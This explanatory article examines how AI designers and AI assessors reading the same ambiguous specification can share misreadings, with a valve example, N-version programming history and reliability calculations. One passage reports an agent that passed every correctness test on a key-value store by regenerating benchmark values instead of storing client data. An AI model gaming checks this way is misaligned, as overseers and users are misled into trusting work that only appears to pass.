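# Shared misreading of a specification by AI designers and AI assessors

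## How one ambiguous requirement can mislead both the designer and the assessor

A *specification* is the written statement of what a system must do. The *designer* builds the system from it, and the *assessor* judges the result against the same text by review, tests or scoring. Either may be a person or an AI system. A shared misreading happens when both interpret a requirement in the same unintended way, so the assessor accepts the designer's error.

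Software engineers knew of this danger in the 1970s, when designers and assessors were people. It matters more now that AI systems do both jobs. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) describes AI review as the industry's dominant answer to quality problems in AI-written code, with tools such as CodeRabbit and GitHub Copilot used by tens of thousands of engineering teams. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) calls the distance between an informal requirement and a program's precise behaviour the "intent gap", and argues that AI-written code widens it enormously.

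### The valve

Take a one-line requirement for a pressure vessel:

> Close the valve if the pressure is above 80 bar for three readings.

One reader takes this to mean three in a row. Another takes it to mean any three. Each has given the sentence one definite meaning, which shows in the behaviour that reader expects, and the usual word for such a meaning is a *reading*. (The word is unlucky here. From now on a reading is an interpretation, and the sensor delivers values.) The two readings part company on the values 82, 81, 79, 83:

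| Sensor value (bar) | 82 | 81 | 79 | 83 | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count under "three in a row" | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | stays open |
| Count under "any three" | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | closes |

Suppose the plant's engineers meant any three, because their sensor occasionally drops a value and one low number should not restart the count. An AI designer reads the sentence as three in a row. Its code correctly implements that reading by adding one to a counter for each value above 80, resetting it to zero at any other value, and closing the valve when the counter reaches three.

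An AI assessor now gets the same sentence and also reads it as three in a row. It reviews the code, finds the counter and the reset, and reports that they match the requirement. Then it writes two tests: 81, 82, 83 must close the valve, and 82, 81, 79, 83 must leave it open. Both pass. The assessor chose the second test carefully, to check that the reset works. That test has the only input in the exercise that could have exposed the mistake, but the assessor gave it the wrong expected result.

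Both parties have made a *misreading*, meaning that their reading differs from what the people who wanted the system intended. The code, the review and the tests agree, so nothing signals an error. Fifty more tests by the same assessor would still leave the valve open at 83 bar. Testers use the word *oracle* for whatever decides the correct output in a test, such as a reference program or a person. Here the oracle is the assessor's own reading, so the tests measure only how well the code matches that reading. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, describe the same mechanism for a single agent that writes both the code and the tests. If the agent misinterprets the specification, its code and tests can agree with each other but not with the specification. The same thing happens with two agents if they separately arrive at the same wrong interpretation.

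The designer and the assessor may not ask what a requirement means because neither notices that it is ambiguous. Berry, Kamsties and Krieger (2003), in *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification*, describe unconscious disambiguation, in which a reader takes the first meaning that comes to mind for the only one. Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001) had already observed that customers and developers can disagree about a requirement without knowing it. Language models behave similarly when they write code. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) reports that a model given a requirement with several plausible interpretations implicitly chooses one and implements it. In a sense it has to choose, because the program must do something when the 79 arrives.

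*Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming task that asked for the deletion of "repeating" connections in a network. That could mean deleting all copies of any connection that appears more than once, or keeping the first copy and deleting the others. DeepSeek-V3 generated 20 programs for the task, and all 20 kept the first copy. The intended meaning was to delete all copies, as a worked example in the task showed. An assessor running on the same model would probably have read the word the same way as the designer, although these were 20 samples from one model rather than a designer and an assessor.

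It is less clear how often a capable agent makes this mistake. Sion and April's own experiment produced no shared misreading, because the designer's program was correct in all 15 runs on three small services. However, after a pilot they had rewritten one of the three specifications to state four subtle points precisely, and precise text leaves much less opportunity for misreading.

### What comparing readers can reveal

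The valve sentence is *ambiguous*, meaning it can be understood in two or more ways. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, "Prioritize VIP traffic", which a networking team and a billing team may understand differently. Comparing several people's interpretations works well for finding ambiguity as long as at least one person takes the other meaning. An assessor who thought the valve sentence meant any three high readings, consecutive or not, would have expected the valve to close on 82, 81, 79, 83, and the test would have failed. The choice of input matters too, because the valve closes on 81, 82, 83 under either interpretation, so that test would not reveal the disagreement.

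An *omission* leaves the behaviour unstated. The valve sentence gives no instruction for a sensor that returns nothing or for reopening the valve. Under the any-three reading, it also omits the period over which the three values are counted, so a sentence can be both ambiguous and incomplete. Readers fill such gaps with their own defaults. If those defaults differ, a comparison can reveal the gap, but only if somebody thinks to try an input affected by it. Krentsel and colleagues describe an agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves data under a label and returns it on request. The agent achieved a sixfold gain and passed every correctness test by regenerating the benchmark's predictable values instead of storing them. The requirements did not state that a store must keep the data its clients give it, and the researchers admit that it had not occurred to them to write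 that down.

Older experience with human teams suggests that comparing independently written programs catches many of these problems but misses some. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a project in which three teams programmed the same reactor protection system. Omissions and ambiguities in the specification led to five faults that each appeared in only one version and two that each appeared in two versions. Comparing only the two versions that shared a fault could not have revealed it.

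A reader can also misread a clear text. "Above 80 bar" excludes 80, so a programmer who closes the valve at exactly 80 has misunderstood plain words. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes what is probably a case of this in security software that AI agents wrote and checked with a theorem prover. FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme, comes in several sizes. The agent's code packed two bits of the message into each coefficient, which is right for the smallest size but wrong for the larger ones. All the proofs succeeded, but they covered run-time errors, not whether the output matched the standard. The code also passed the official test cases for the smallest size, and only the official answers for the larger sizes exposed the fault. In a second program, the agent swapped two fields in the formula for an SSH session key. The error appeared when the program tried to exchange encrypted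 data with OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation.

In both cases, an outside party that had read the standard correctly caught the error. Comparing interpretations should work well on clear text, because most readers understand it correctly. It fails when a passage is so hard that everyone misreads it the same way, or when both interpretations come from the same reader. Philipp warns that an agent writing both code and tests "can satisfy both with the same wrong assumption".

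It is hard to tell from outside whether the agent misunderstood the SSH formula or understood it and copied it wrongly. The difference matters when counting *specification faults*, which are product faults caused by ambiguous, missing or wrong text rather than by a slip in carrying out a correct reading. A misunderstanding of clear text fits neither description well, so anyone counting specification faults has to decide how to treat such cases.

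Finally, the text may be clear and state the wrong requirement. Suppose the specification gives a pressure of 80 bar for a vessel that is safe only up to 60. Every competent reader will agree about what the sentence means, so comparing their readings will not reveal the error, however many readers there are. Sion and April separate the gap between what people need and what the specification states from the gap between the specification and the program. They hold that checking against the specification can close only the second gap. Krentsel and colleagues make the corresponding point that reviewers who all rely on the same requirements judge from the same premises, so further reviews give no new evidence that the requirements match anyone's intent. An assessor might still object to the 80 bar, but that objection would come from knowledge of pressure vessels.

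### N-version programming

Having separate people do the same work and comparing the results is an old check. In 1834 Dionysius Lardner, writing about Charles Babbage's calculating engine, recommended giving a computation to "separate and independent computers", who were then people, and preferably having them use different methods. The modern form began at the University of California, Los Angeles, in early 1975. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, recalls that it was first called "redundant programming" and became *N-version programming* within two years. He and Chen proposed it as a software counterpart to a standard hardware technique, in which engineers install three copies of a circuit and use the majority output, so that one broken copy does no harm.

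Three copies of a program are useless for this purpose, because each copy contains the same bugs. Chen and Avizienis therefore wanted separate teams to each write a program from the same specification. These programs, called *versions*, run side by side on the same inputs and vote on every output. Developers can also use the versions before release for *back-to-back testing*, in which they run them on the same inputs and investigate every difference in output.

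The hope was that separate teams would make different mistakes. Avizienis calls this a "fundamental conjecture", and Bishop distinguishes it from the much stronger assumption that versions fail independently, in which case one could multiply their failure rates. The scheme is vulnerable to *coincident failure*, when two or more versions fail on the same input, whether or not their outputs match. If the outputs differ, comparing them still reveals a problem, but if a majority of the versions give the same wrong output, the vote selects it.

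The UCLA group kept its teams apart to prevent "fault leaks", which could occur through a casual conversation or a flawed manual that two teams shared. Teams could not talk to each other, and they sent questions about the specification in writing to a coordinating team. These rules removed many causes of *common-mode errors*, in which one cause produces errors in several supposedly separate parts. But every team still needed the specification, and Avizienis warned that ambiguities and omissions in it were likely to push otherwise independent teams toward related faults. His group also tried starting teams from three different specifications of one program, one in English and two in more formal notations.

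### Where the designer and the assessor differ from two versions

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, see renewed promise in N-version programming because AI agents can produce many versions of a program far more easily than a researcher can recruit human teams. An AI designer and an AI assessor working from the same specification resemble a two-version system. Two versions cannot form a majority, so, as Avizienis notes, they can reveal a disagreement but cannot settle it, and somebody has to stop the system or call for help. Revealing a disagreement is still useful to the buyer of an assessment. In both arrangements, though, if the two sides make the same mistake, comparing them shows no disagreement.

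A closer precedent is the recovery block, which grew out of reliability research at the University of Newcastle upon Tyne. One program computes a result, and an acceptance test checks whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the system returns to its earlier state and tries a spare program. Avizienis points out that the original description did not explicitly require that the programs and the test be written independently of each other. People setting up AI agents can easily omit the same requirement.

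An assessor of this kind commits to much less than a second version does. A second version has to produce an output for every input, so its code either closes the valve on 82, 81, 79, 83 or leaves it open. An assessor that only accepts or rejects can accept a counter with a reset because it looks sensible, without deciding what the sentence means. An assessor that writes tests with expected outputs behaves like a second version, but only on the inputs it tests.

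The assessor may also see the design. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs from five language models and had the models write tests for them. Tests written from the task description alone caught about 25% of the faults, while tests that a model wrote after the faulty code caught about 14%. Once a model had the code, adding the task description made no significant difference. The faults were of all sorts, not just misreadings, and the models were smaller, cheaper ones. Still, we would expect this result if the assessor picks up the designer's reading before forming its own. In Sion and April's study, however, an assessor with access to the code caught slightly more planted faults than one without it (93.7% against 90.6%), but the code it had seen was correct.

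In back-to-back testing, people investigate disagreements, but in the usual agent workflow a failed test goes straight back to the designer, which revises the code until the assessor accepts it. Suppose the assessor had read the valve sentence as meaning any three. Its test would fail, the designer would remove the reset, and the test would then pass. The resulting code would be right only by luck. If the designer and assessor had each started with the other's interpretation, the same process would have made correct code wrong. Either way, the repair removes the only evidence that the sentence has two meanings, and the engineers, who could have quickly clarified it, are never asked. Sion and April let the designer reject a failed test that it judges to contradict the specification, and they want a person to see which tests the designer disputed and why.

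## Calculating what agreement is worth when both sides read the same text

When an assessor accepts a design, the buyer has some reason to think the design is right. How much reason depends on how often the designer and the assessor are wrong together. Multiplying their error rates gives that frequency only if they fail independently, meaning that an error by one makes an error by the other no more likely. In that case, if each is wrong on 1% of inputs, both are wrong on one input in ten thousand. Two readers of the same unclear sentence do not err independently, even if they never communicate.

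### Two readers from one population

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained this for N-version programming. They imagined a large population of programmers, each of whom could have written a version of the program. For any input x, let t(x) be the proportion of those versions that fail on x, which is also the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on x. Most inputs are easy, so t(x) is near zero, but it may be high for an input that depends on an unclear clause in the specification.

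Now pick two versions separately. On a given input, each fails with probability t(x), so both fail with probability t(x) × t(x). Nobody knows which input will come next, so we average over all inputs, giving more weight to the common ones. If E[ ] stands for that average, the chance of a joint failure is E[t²]. The independent calculation does things in the other order: it averages first and then squares, which gives (E[t])². The gap between the two is the variance of t, a measure of how much t changes from input to input:

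> E[t²] = (E[t])² + Var(t)

Because a variance is never negative, two versions fail together at least as often as the independent calculation predicts. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins that don't affect each other, each of which comes up tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the condition is random but the same for both coins, each coin comes up tails half the time overall, but both come up tails together 26% of the time instead of the 25% that the independent calculation predicts.

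The gap can be much wider when the text is ambiguous. Suppose 1% of a system's inputs involve an ambiguous clause that 60% of readers misread, and each version fails on 0.1% of the other inputs.

| Inputs | Share of all inputs | One version fails (t) | Both fail (t²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch the ambiguous clause | 1% | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| All others | 99% | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Weighted average | | 0.00699 | 0.0036 |

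Both versions fail on 0.0036 of inputs, about 74 times the 0.000049 predicted by squaring the single-version failure rate of 0.00699. When the first version fails, the second also fails about 52% of the time, because the first failure is strong evidence that the input involved the bad clause.

Before any comparison, the designer's output is wrong on 0.70% of inputs. If a second version produces the same output, the chance of an error falls to 0.36%, so agreement roughly halves the risk. An analyst who assumed the two versions fail independently would have put the remaining risk at 0.005%.

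The model assumes that the versions are a random sample from the population and that inputs arrive independently in a stable pattern of use. At a plant where 5% of inputs touch the clause, joint failure rises to 1.8%. The figures are also averages over many possible pairs. If each reader settles on one meaning of the clause and keeps to it, the 0.36% average comes from 36% of pairs failing together on the entire 1% of inputs that touch the clause, while the other pairs hardly ever fail together. The buyer has only one pair and doesn't know which kind it is.

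Adding versions reduces system failures, but by less than it would if versions failed independently. For an invented population of versions with an average failure rate of 0.0002, Eckhardt and Lee calculated how many voting versions would bring the system's failure rate below one in a billion. Their model gave seventeen, compared with five under the formula that assumes independence. The model fits what Ron and colleagues found in 48 programs written by coding agents, where many joint failures traced back to hard or ambiguous passages in the specification.

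### Readers from two populations

A designer and an assessor that run on the same model with similar instructions come close to being two draws from one population. Often, though, they are different models, or a model and a person. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the result to two populations, A and B, each with its own failure chances tA(x) and tB(x). The derivation is the same, except that a covariance takes the place of the variance:

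> E[tA × tB] = E[tA] × E[tB] + Cov(tA, tB)

The covariance is positive when inputs that are unusually hard for A also tend to be unusually hard for B. It is negative when A's hard inputs tend to be B's easy ones, and then the two fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

For example, suppose A's readers misread the clause above 60% of the time, and B's readers equally often misread a different clause that affects another 1% of inputs. Each population still fails on 0.7% of inputs, but joint failure drops to 0.000013, about a quarter of what independence would predict. Joint failure would be impossible only if, on every input, at least one population never failed. Salako and Strigini (2013) state this condition in general form in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*

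Suppose instead that B's readers misread the same clause as A's, but only 10% of the time. The covariance is now positive, and a reader from A and a reader from B fail together at a rate of 0.0006, which is 43 times the independent prediction but a sixth of the rate for two readers from A. Two readers from B would do better still, at 0.0001. Someone choosing an assessor should therefore compare joint failure rates, because even a good pair can fail together far more often than independence predicts.

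When both sides read the same specification, an ambiguous sentence pushes the covariance up, because both have to interpret it correctly. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project, and concluded that developers have to measure the dependence. The same applies to two AI models, because having different names does not establish that different passages are hard for them.

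Bishop describes a follow-up to the reactor-protection project in which researchers switched individual faults on and measured how often each pair caused failures together. Most of the pairs that coincided unusually often came from known problems in the requirements. In the pairs that coincided least, one program could only be wrong by giving a 1 and the other only by giving a 0. Such faults can never cause a joint failure, because the correct output is always either 1 or 0. Similarly, a reader who closes the valve too readily and one who closes it too reluctantly will never both be wrong about the same sequence of pressures.

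Assessment methods can complement each other too. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) analysed an experiment in which students trained either to check railway-signalling code or to test it, then looked for eight planted faults in each of two programs. The formula also applies here, with faults in place of inputs and the chance of missing a fault in place of t. The covariance between checking and testing was slightly positive (0.004) on the first program and negative (−0.038) on the second. On the second program, one check and one test together would miss 17.9% of the faults, compared with 21.7% if they missed faults independently and 25.3% for two checks.

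The two groups tended to miss different faults. Across both programs, checkers missed 70% of the faults that involved one rule for labelling train routes, while testers missed 29%. The checkers did better on the other faults. This supports mixing methods, but it is weaker evidence about misreading, because tests can repeat the same misreading as the code, as they did for the valve.

Both models also assume that nothing passes between the two sides and that no chance event affects both. Salako and Strigini drop these assumptions, which adds a covariance term for influences such as clarifications or a common set of tests. Suppose a coordinator explains the ambiguous clause to both sides and the explanation is wrong one time in ten. Both sides are then wrong 10% of the time. If each side had independently obtained an equally reliable explanation, both would be wrong only 1% of the time, so the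 extra covariance is nine percentage points.

Even so, the common explanation is much better than the original clause alone, which both sides misread in 36% of cases. Salako and Strigini treat this as a trade-off, in which communication can make joint errors more likely to match while making errors rarer overall. But comparing the two sides no longer reveals errors on that clause, because if both follow the same explanation, they will agree even when it is wrong.

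### The share of readers who take the wrong sense

Suppose a clause can be read in two ways, and a share w of readers choose the wrong one. If the designer and the assessor are drawn independently from all readers, both are wrong with probability w², they disagree with probability 2w(1 − w), and both are right with probability (1 − w)².

| w | Both wrong | They differ | Both right | Of the pairs that agree, share agreeing on the wrong sense |
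|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25% | 9.5% | 90.25% | 0.3% |
| 0.20 | 4% | 32% | 64% | 6% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.80 | 64% | 32% | 4% | 94% |
| 0.95 | 90.25% | 9.5% | 0.25% | 99.7% |

An ambiguous clause is more dangerous when most readers lean toward the wrong reading than when they split evenly. When w is 0.5, half of all pairs disagree about the clause, which gives somebody a reason to ask what it means. When w is 0.95, two readers are both wrong 90% of the time and disagree less than 10% of the time.

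In the first and last rows, a pair of readers will disagree 9.5% of the time, even though nearly everyone understands the clause at w = 0.05 and nearly everyone misunderstands it at w = 0.95. Counting disagreements therefore can't distinguish these clauses. That requires someone who knows the intended meaning, or evidence from outside the text.

When more than half of readers misread a clause, agreement is evidence that the designer is wrong. For the clause that 60% of readers misread, the designer starts with a 60% chance of being wrong. If the assessor agrees, that chance rises to 69%. Majority voting has the same problem. Eckhardt and Lee considered inputs on which 60% of programmers err and found that adding versions makes the system worse. Three voters choose the wrong answer 65% of the time, and five do so 68% of the time.

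Asking more readers helps if somebody investigates every dissent instead of counting votes. If w, the chance that a reader takes the wrong sense, is 0.5, four readers are enough for a 90% chance that at least one takes the intended sense. If w is 0.95, it takes 45. The task of deleting "repeating" connections may have a high w, since DeepSeek-V3 misread it in all 20 programs. That result would have a chance below 5% unless w for that model and wording were above about 0.86.

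The clause most likely to be misread also limits how much improvement a second version can guarantee. Popov and Strigini (2001), in *The Reliability of Diverse Systems*, gave each possible fault its own probability of ending up in a version. The probability that two separately developed versions both contain a fault is the square of that number, so the pair's average failure rate is at most the single version's rate multiplied by the probability of the likeliest fault. If every fault has a probability below 0.1, a second version cuts the average failure rate at least tenfold. If one misreading has a probability of 0.95, the guaranteed reduction is only about 5%, however careful the programmers are everywhere else. The actual reduction may be much larger if that clause rarely matters in use.

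The table assumes that there is only one way to misread a clause. If 40% of readers misread it one way and 20% another, two readers are still both wrong 36% of the time, but they share a misreading only 20% of the time. In the other 16% of cases, the difference will show on an input for which the two misreadings produce different outputs. If the program answers only yes or no, there may be no such input that both readers get wrong. *Experiments in Fault Tolerant Software Reliability* (McAllister, Tai and Vouk, 1987) separates agreement from correctness because, with two possible outputs, all wrong answers agree. When a program outputs a number, two unrelated slips will rarely produce the same wrong number, but two readers with the same misreading can produce it every time.

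The table also assumes that each reader's interpretation is an independent draw. If both readers are copies of a model that always resolves the clause the same way, w is either 0 or 1, and comparing their readings can reveal nothing about the clause.

Suppose the two sides compare their programs and correctly repair every difference. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) examines the pessimistic case in which joint failures always produce identical outputs. Each program becomes more reliable, but the pair does not, because this process removes only failures on inputs that the other program handles correctly. After exhaustive testing, the two programs fail on exactly the same inputs and agree on everything, so their agreement carries no information about the remaining faults.

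### Which errors escape an assessment

These results make it possible to estimate how many of a designer's errors an assessor misses. The rates below are invented for illustration. A designer working through 1,000 requirements misreads 2% of them and makes a slip in carrying out 5%. The assessor shares 60% of the misreadings and catches the rest, and it misses 10% of the slips.

For each kind of error, the calculation multiplies the number of errors by the chance that the assessor misses one, then adds up the results. Littlewood and colleagues use the same sum, fault by fault, in their railway analysis. The last column repeats the calculation for an assessor that misses only 1% of slips.

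| | Errors made | Escape if the assessor misses 10% of slips | Escape if it misses 1% of slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreadings | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Slips | 50 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 70 | 17 | 12.5 |
| Misreadings as a share of the total | 29% | 71% | 96% |

Misreadings make up 29% of the designer's errors but 71% of those the assessor misses. Making the assessor ten times better at catching slips would reduce missed errors by only about a quarter, and misreadings would make up 96% of those that remained. Halving the proportion of misreadings that the assessor shares, from 60% to 30%, would help more, cutting missed errors from 17 to 11. A similar shift has occurred in human projects. In one reactor-trip experiment that Bishop reviews, specification faults were 12 of the 104 faults found but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing.

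The 60% figure matters most, and it is consistent with a misreading rate of only 2%. If one requirement in thirty is ambiguous and 60% of readers misread each of those, a designer misreads 2% of all requirements, and an assessor from the same population shares 60% of the designer's misreadings. The overlap is this high because some requirements are much more likely to be misread than others, which is what the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula measures. An analyst who assumed independence would expect the assessor to share only 2% of the designer's misreadings, would predict 0.4 escaped misreadings instead of 12, and would conclude that slips were the main danger.

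With these error rates, misreadings make up most of the escapes whenever the assessor shares more than 25% of the designer's misreadings. For the assessor that misses only 1% of slips, the threshold is 2.5%. A buyer without a good estimate of the shared proportion can at least ask whether it is likely to be below the threshold.

The rate of missed slips is harder to reduce than the last column suggests. Running the same assessor twice does not cut it from 10% to 1%, because slips that were hard to see the first time are still hard to see the second time. On the first railway program, one check missed 41% of the planted faults on average. If two separate checks missed faults independently, 17% would get past both, but Littlewood and colleagues estimate that 23.5% would.

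The sum also counts every error equally. A misreading that affects one input in a million may matter less than a slip that affects one in a hundred, so a buyer who cares about failures in use should weight each error by how often it causes a failure. The table omits requirements that are clear but wrong.

An assessor that reads the specification correctly might still miss the designer's misreading, for instance by testing the valve only on 81, 82 and 83. If it missed a quarter of the eight misreadings it does not share, two more would escape, and misreadings would make up 14 of the 19 escaped errors.

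The most fragile assumption is that every disagreement ends with the right reading. An assessor from the same population as the designer also misreads 20 requirements. It shares twelve of these misreadings with the designer, and on the other eight it rejects correct work. If a person settles each dispute correctly, these eight rejections are false alarms that only take time to resolve. If the designer always accepts the assessor's reading, it corrects its own eight unshared misreadings but introduces errors in eight requirements it had understood. The product then contains the assessor's 20 misreadings instead of the designer's 20, so the assessment hasn't reduced the number of misreadings.

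## Tracing shared faults to the specification in experiments with human programmers

How much an assessment misses depends heavily on what share of the designer's misreadings the assessor repeats. Much of the older evidence on shared misreadings comes from N-version experiments, because researchers could check each fault against all the programs. Bishop reviewed the early experiments and concluded that the specification was the major cause of the faults that programs shared. Whether he was right depends on how one decides that a fault came from the specification, and the experimenters did not all use the same criteria.

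### Deciding whether a fault came from the text

Two programs can fail on the same input for unrelated reasons, so a joint failure doesn't prove a shared mistake. In *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation*, Walker and Caglayan (1991) distinguish a *conceptual error*, a programmer's misconception about what the program should do, from a *logical error*, the defect that makes the program fail. One misconception can produce different defects in different programs, so it helps to start by writing down the rule that each faulty program follows. For the valve, that rule would be "any value of 80 or below resets the count".

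If two programs follow the same unintended rule, or nearly the same one, four questions help to find where it came from:

1. Does the wording allow the faulty reading? Put the rule next to the sentence and ask whether a careful reader could defend it. "For three readings" allows a reset, but "above 80 bar" does not allow closing the valve at exactly 80. If the text leaves the case out, the fault comes from an omission.
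2. Did separate readers reach it? They are separate only if they did not talk to each other or get the same explanation from a coordinator. Twenty programs from one language model are closer to one reader than to twenty.
3. Does rewording remove it? Give the corrected sentence to new readers and see whether the fault comes back. Programmers who have already watched their own program fail are no use here, because they know the answer.
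4. Whose reading does the oracle embody? A program is faulty only by comparison with something. If the reference program or the tests contain the misreading, correct programs will look faulty and programs with the same misreading will look correct.

A fault shared by ten programs may have nothing to do with the specification's wording, because people with similar training overlook the same special cases even in clear text. Rewording the specification gives much better evidence of whether the wording is at fault, because it changes only the text. The early experiments rarely tried this under controlled conditions.

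In *Simulating Specification Errors and Ambiguities in Systems Employing Design Diversity*, Voas and Kassab describe a tool they built to simulate specification errors and ambiguities in an N-version system. They use the observed effects to predict how likely the versions are to fail together. Such a simulation can show how much damage a wrong or ambiguous sentence would do, but not how many readers would misread it.

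### The KFK reactor-trip experiment

Gmeiner and Voges published one of the first of these experiments in 1980. At KFK, the nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe, programmers wrote three versions of a reactor shutdown program from one specification, each in a different language. As noted earlier, specification faults made up 12 of the 104 faults at first. After acceptance testing, 18 faults were left, including 10 specification faults that Bishop describes as "still present".

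The words "still present" suggest that the 18 faults belong to the original 104. It is also possible that the 104 were the faults found up to that point and the 18 came on top of them. The percentages depend on which is true:

| | Specification faults that remained | Other faults that remained |
|---|---|---|
| The 18 are among the 104 | 10 of 12 (83%) | 8 of 92 (9%) |
| The 18 are additional | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 100 (8%) |

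The first row is the more natural interpretation. In either case, specification faults were more than five times as likely as other faults to get through acceptance testing.

One possible explanation, as in the valve example, is that whoever wrote the tests misread the specification in the same way as the programmer. Another is that gaps in a specification tend to concern unusual situations, such as a sensor that returns nothing, and a test set may include few of those. The totals aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations. The difference matters to a buyer because more tests would help with rare situations but not with an assessor who expects the wrong result.

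In ten cases, two of the three versions had the same fault. Bishop links these cases to the specification, which was incomplete and ambiguous and led programmers to make incorrect and potentially shared design choices. His review doesn't divide the cases by cause, so it doesn't establish that the wording was to blame in all ten.

### The PODS reactor-protection experiment

Bishop, Esp and colleagues (1986) reported in *PODS* on the Project on Diverse Software, which set out to measure how development techniques affect reliability. The techniques included the specification language X-SPEX and both high-level and low-level programming languages. Teams in England, Norway and Finland each built a simple reactor protection system. The programmers were experienced and quality control was good. Back-to-back testing of the finished programs found no design faults. Every fault came from an omission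 or an ambiguity in the requirements.

However, only two of the seven faults in PODS appeared in more than one version. A bad passage in the specification usually misled one team while the other two understood it. PODS is therefore strong evidence that specifications cause faults, but weak evidence that those faults are shared between versions.

The count of seven also leaves out any passage that all three teams misread in the same way, because their programs would then have agreed. We can roughly estimate the number of such passages by assuming that each team independently misreads any troublesome passage with probability w. The chance that exactly one team misreads it is 3w(1 − w)², and the chance that exactly two do is 3w²(1 − w). The ratio of the first to the second is (1 − w)/w. Five faults were made by one team and two by two teams, so this ratio is 5/2 and w = 2/7. The expected number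 of passages that all three teams misread is then 5 × w³ / (3w(1 − w)²), or about 0.27.

This figure is very rough because it rests on only seven faults. It is also likely to be too low, because some passages mislead far more readers than others.

The original comparison had missed at least one fault. In a later re-run of PODS, researchers again used back-to-back testing, but they also compared the new programs with the original ones, which they had been treating as perfect. Bishop reports that this revealed a fault common to the original programs, caused by an incorrect acceptance test. Presumably each team had changed its program to pass the test, which would have put the same error into programs that were otherwise separate. Someone who looked only at the programs and the specification might have blamed the specification's wording, whereas asking the question about the oracle would have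 led them to the acceptance test.

Back-to-back testing found 31 of the 33 unique faults in the re-run. Only the comparison with the original programs revealed the other two. One was a minor calculation error within the permitted tolerance, and the other may not have been a fault under what Bishop calls a quite reasonable interpretation of the specification. So whether to count at least one of the faults depended on whose interpretation the researchers took as correct.

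### Joint failures without a shared misreading

The follow-up study of fault pairs in early PODS programs gives another reason to examine rules before blaming the text. For two faults a and b, the researchers calculated a dependency factor:

> D = P(both fail) / (P(a fails) × P(b fails))

If the faults cause failures independently, D is 1. The measured values ranged from far above 1 to far below it, well beyond what chance would explain. Known problems in the requirements accounted for most of the high values. But some clusters of pairs also had high and nearly equal values of D, even though their faults had little or nothing in common.

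The researchers traced two of these clusters to what Bishop calls *error masking*. Suppose a program shuts down the reactor if any of several conditions is true. If the program miscalculates one condition, its output changes only when all the other conditions are false. Otherwise the output is "shut down" anyway, which hides the mistake.

Let P₀ be the probability that the other conditions are all false. If two programs independently miscalculate a condition at rates a and b, their visible failure rates are roughly aP₀ and bP₀. Both fail visibly at a rate of about abP₀, so:

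> D ≈ abP₀ / (aP₀ × bP₀) = 1/P₀

If the other conditions are all false on only 1% of inputs, D is about 100, even though the two mistakes are unrelated. D depends on P₀ and not on a or b, which explains why so many different pairs had nearly the same value.

Joint failure rates also depend on the inputs. *PODS revisited* (Bishop and Pullen, 1988) studied how the PODS faults behaved and cast doubt on the assumption that software fails with a constant probability. Two programs' failures may therefore look strongly dependent on each other with one set of test data and much less so with another. A high D is a good reason to look for a common misreading, but there may not be one.

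### The NASA four-university experiment

The largest of these fault analyses comes from a NASA project of the 1980s. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) describes twenty versions of one aerospace program. Sixty programmers from four universities worked on them. The program read the accelerometers in an aircraft's navigation unit. The unit had more accelerometers than it needed, so the program had to detect which ones had failed and estimate acceleration from the others.

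*Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance* (Vouk and McAllister, 1990) describes the stages of testing. Teams of two wrote the programs in Pascal, and each program went through 75 acceptance tests. Before certification, the researchers added to the specification all the clarifications and amendments that the teams had received. Twenty new programmers then carried out certification, using 801 designed tests and 400 random ones. Finally, the researchers ran more than 900,000 cases of simulated flight data.

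In a 1989 report, McAllister and colleagues counted 61 distinct faults from the system testing. Seven were shared between versions, and one appeared in 14 of the 20. Most of the shared faults were trivial, and proper testing would easily have caught them. Only two were difficult, and ambiguities in the specification caused both.

One ambiguity concerned the rule for finding a bad sensor. The sensors sat on four faces, and the program compared each pair of faces, making six comparisons. A bad sensor on one face should make the three comparisons involving that face fail, but the specification did not make clear how many failed comparisons should lead a program to isolate a sensor. Nine programs used incorrect rules. Seven isolated a sensor after two or three failures, and two did so after one, two or three.

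These are two different misreadings of the same passage. On an input with two failed comparisons, all nine programs would wrongly go ahead with the isolation. On an input with one failed comparison, the two programs would differ from the seven. Comparing one program from each group would therefore reveal the problem only if a test included an input with one failed comparison.

In a more common fault, fifteen of the twenty programs left certain values uncomputed when a sensor had failed before the program started. Vouk and McAllister trace this to unclear and possibly ambiguous text, together with programmers' limited knowledge of the application. If the computer's memory began as all zeros, most of these programs wrongly declared a system failure and returned zero for the acceleration, so they agreed with each other. When the researchers filled the memory with specially chosen values instead,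 only one program still returned zero, because its own code cleared the variables.

So whether fifteen programs gave the same wrong answer depended partly on what happened to be in memory. A tester can expose a shared omission by filling memory with unusual values before comparing two programs.

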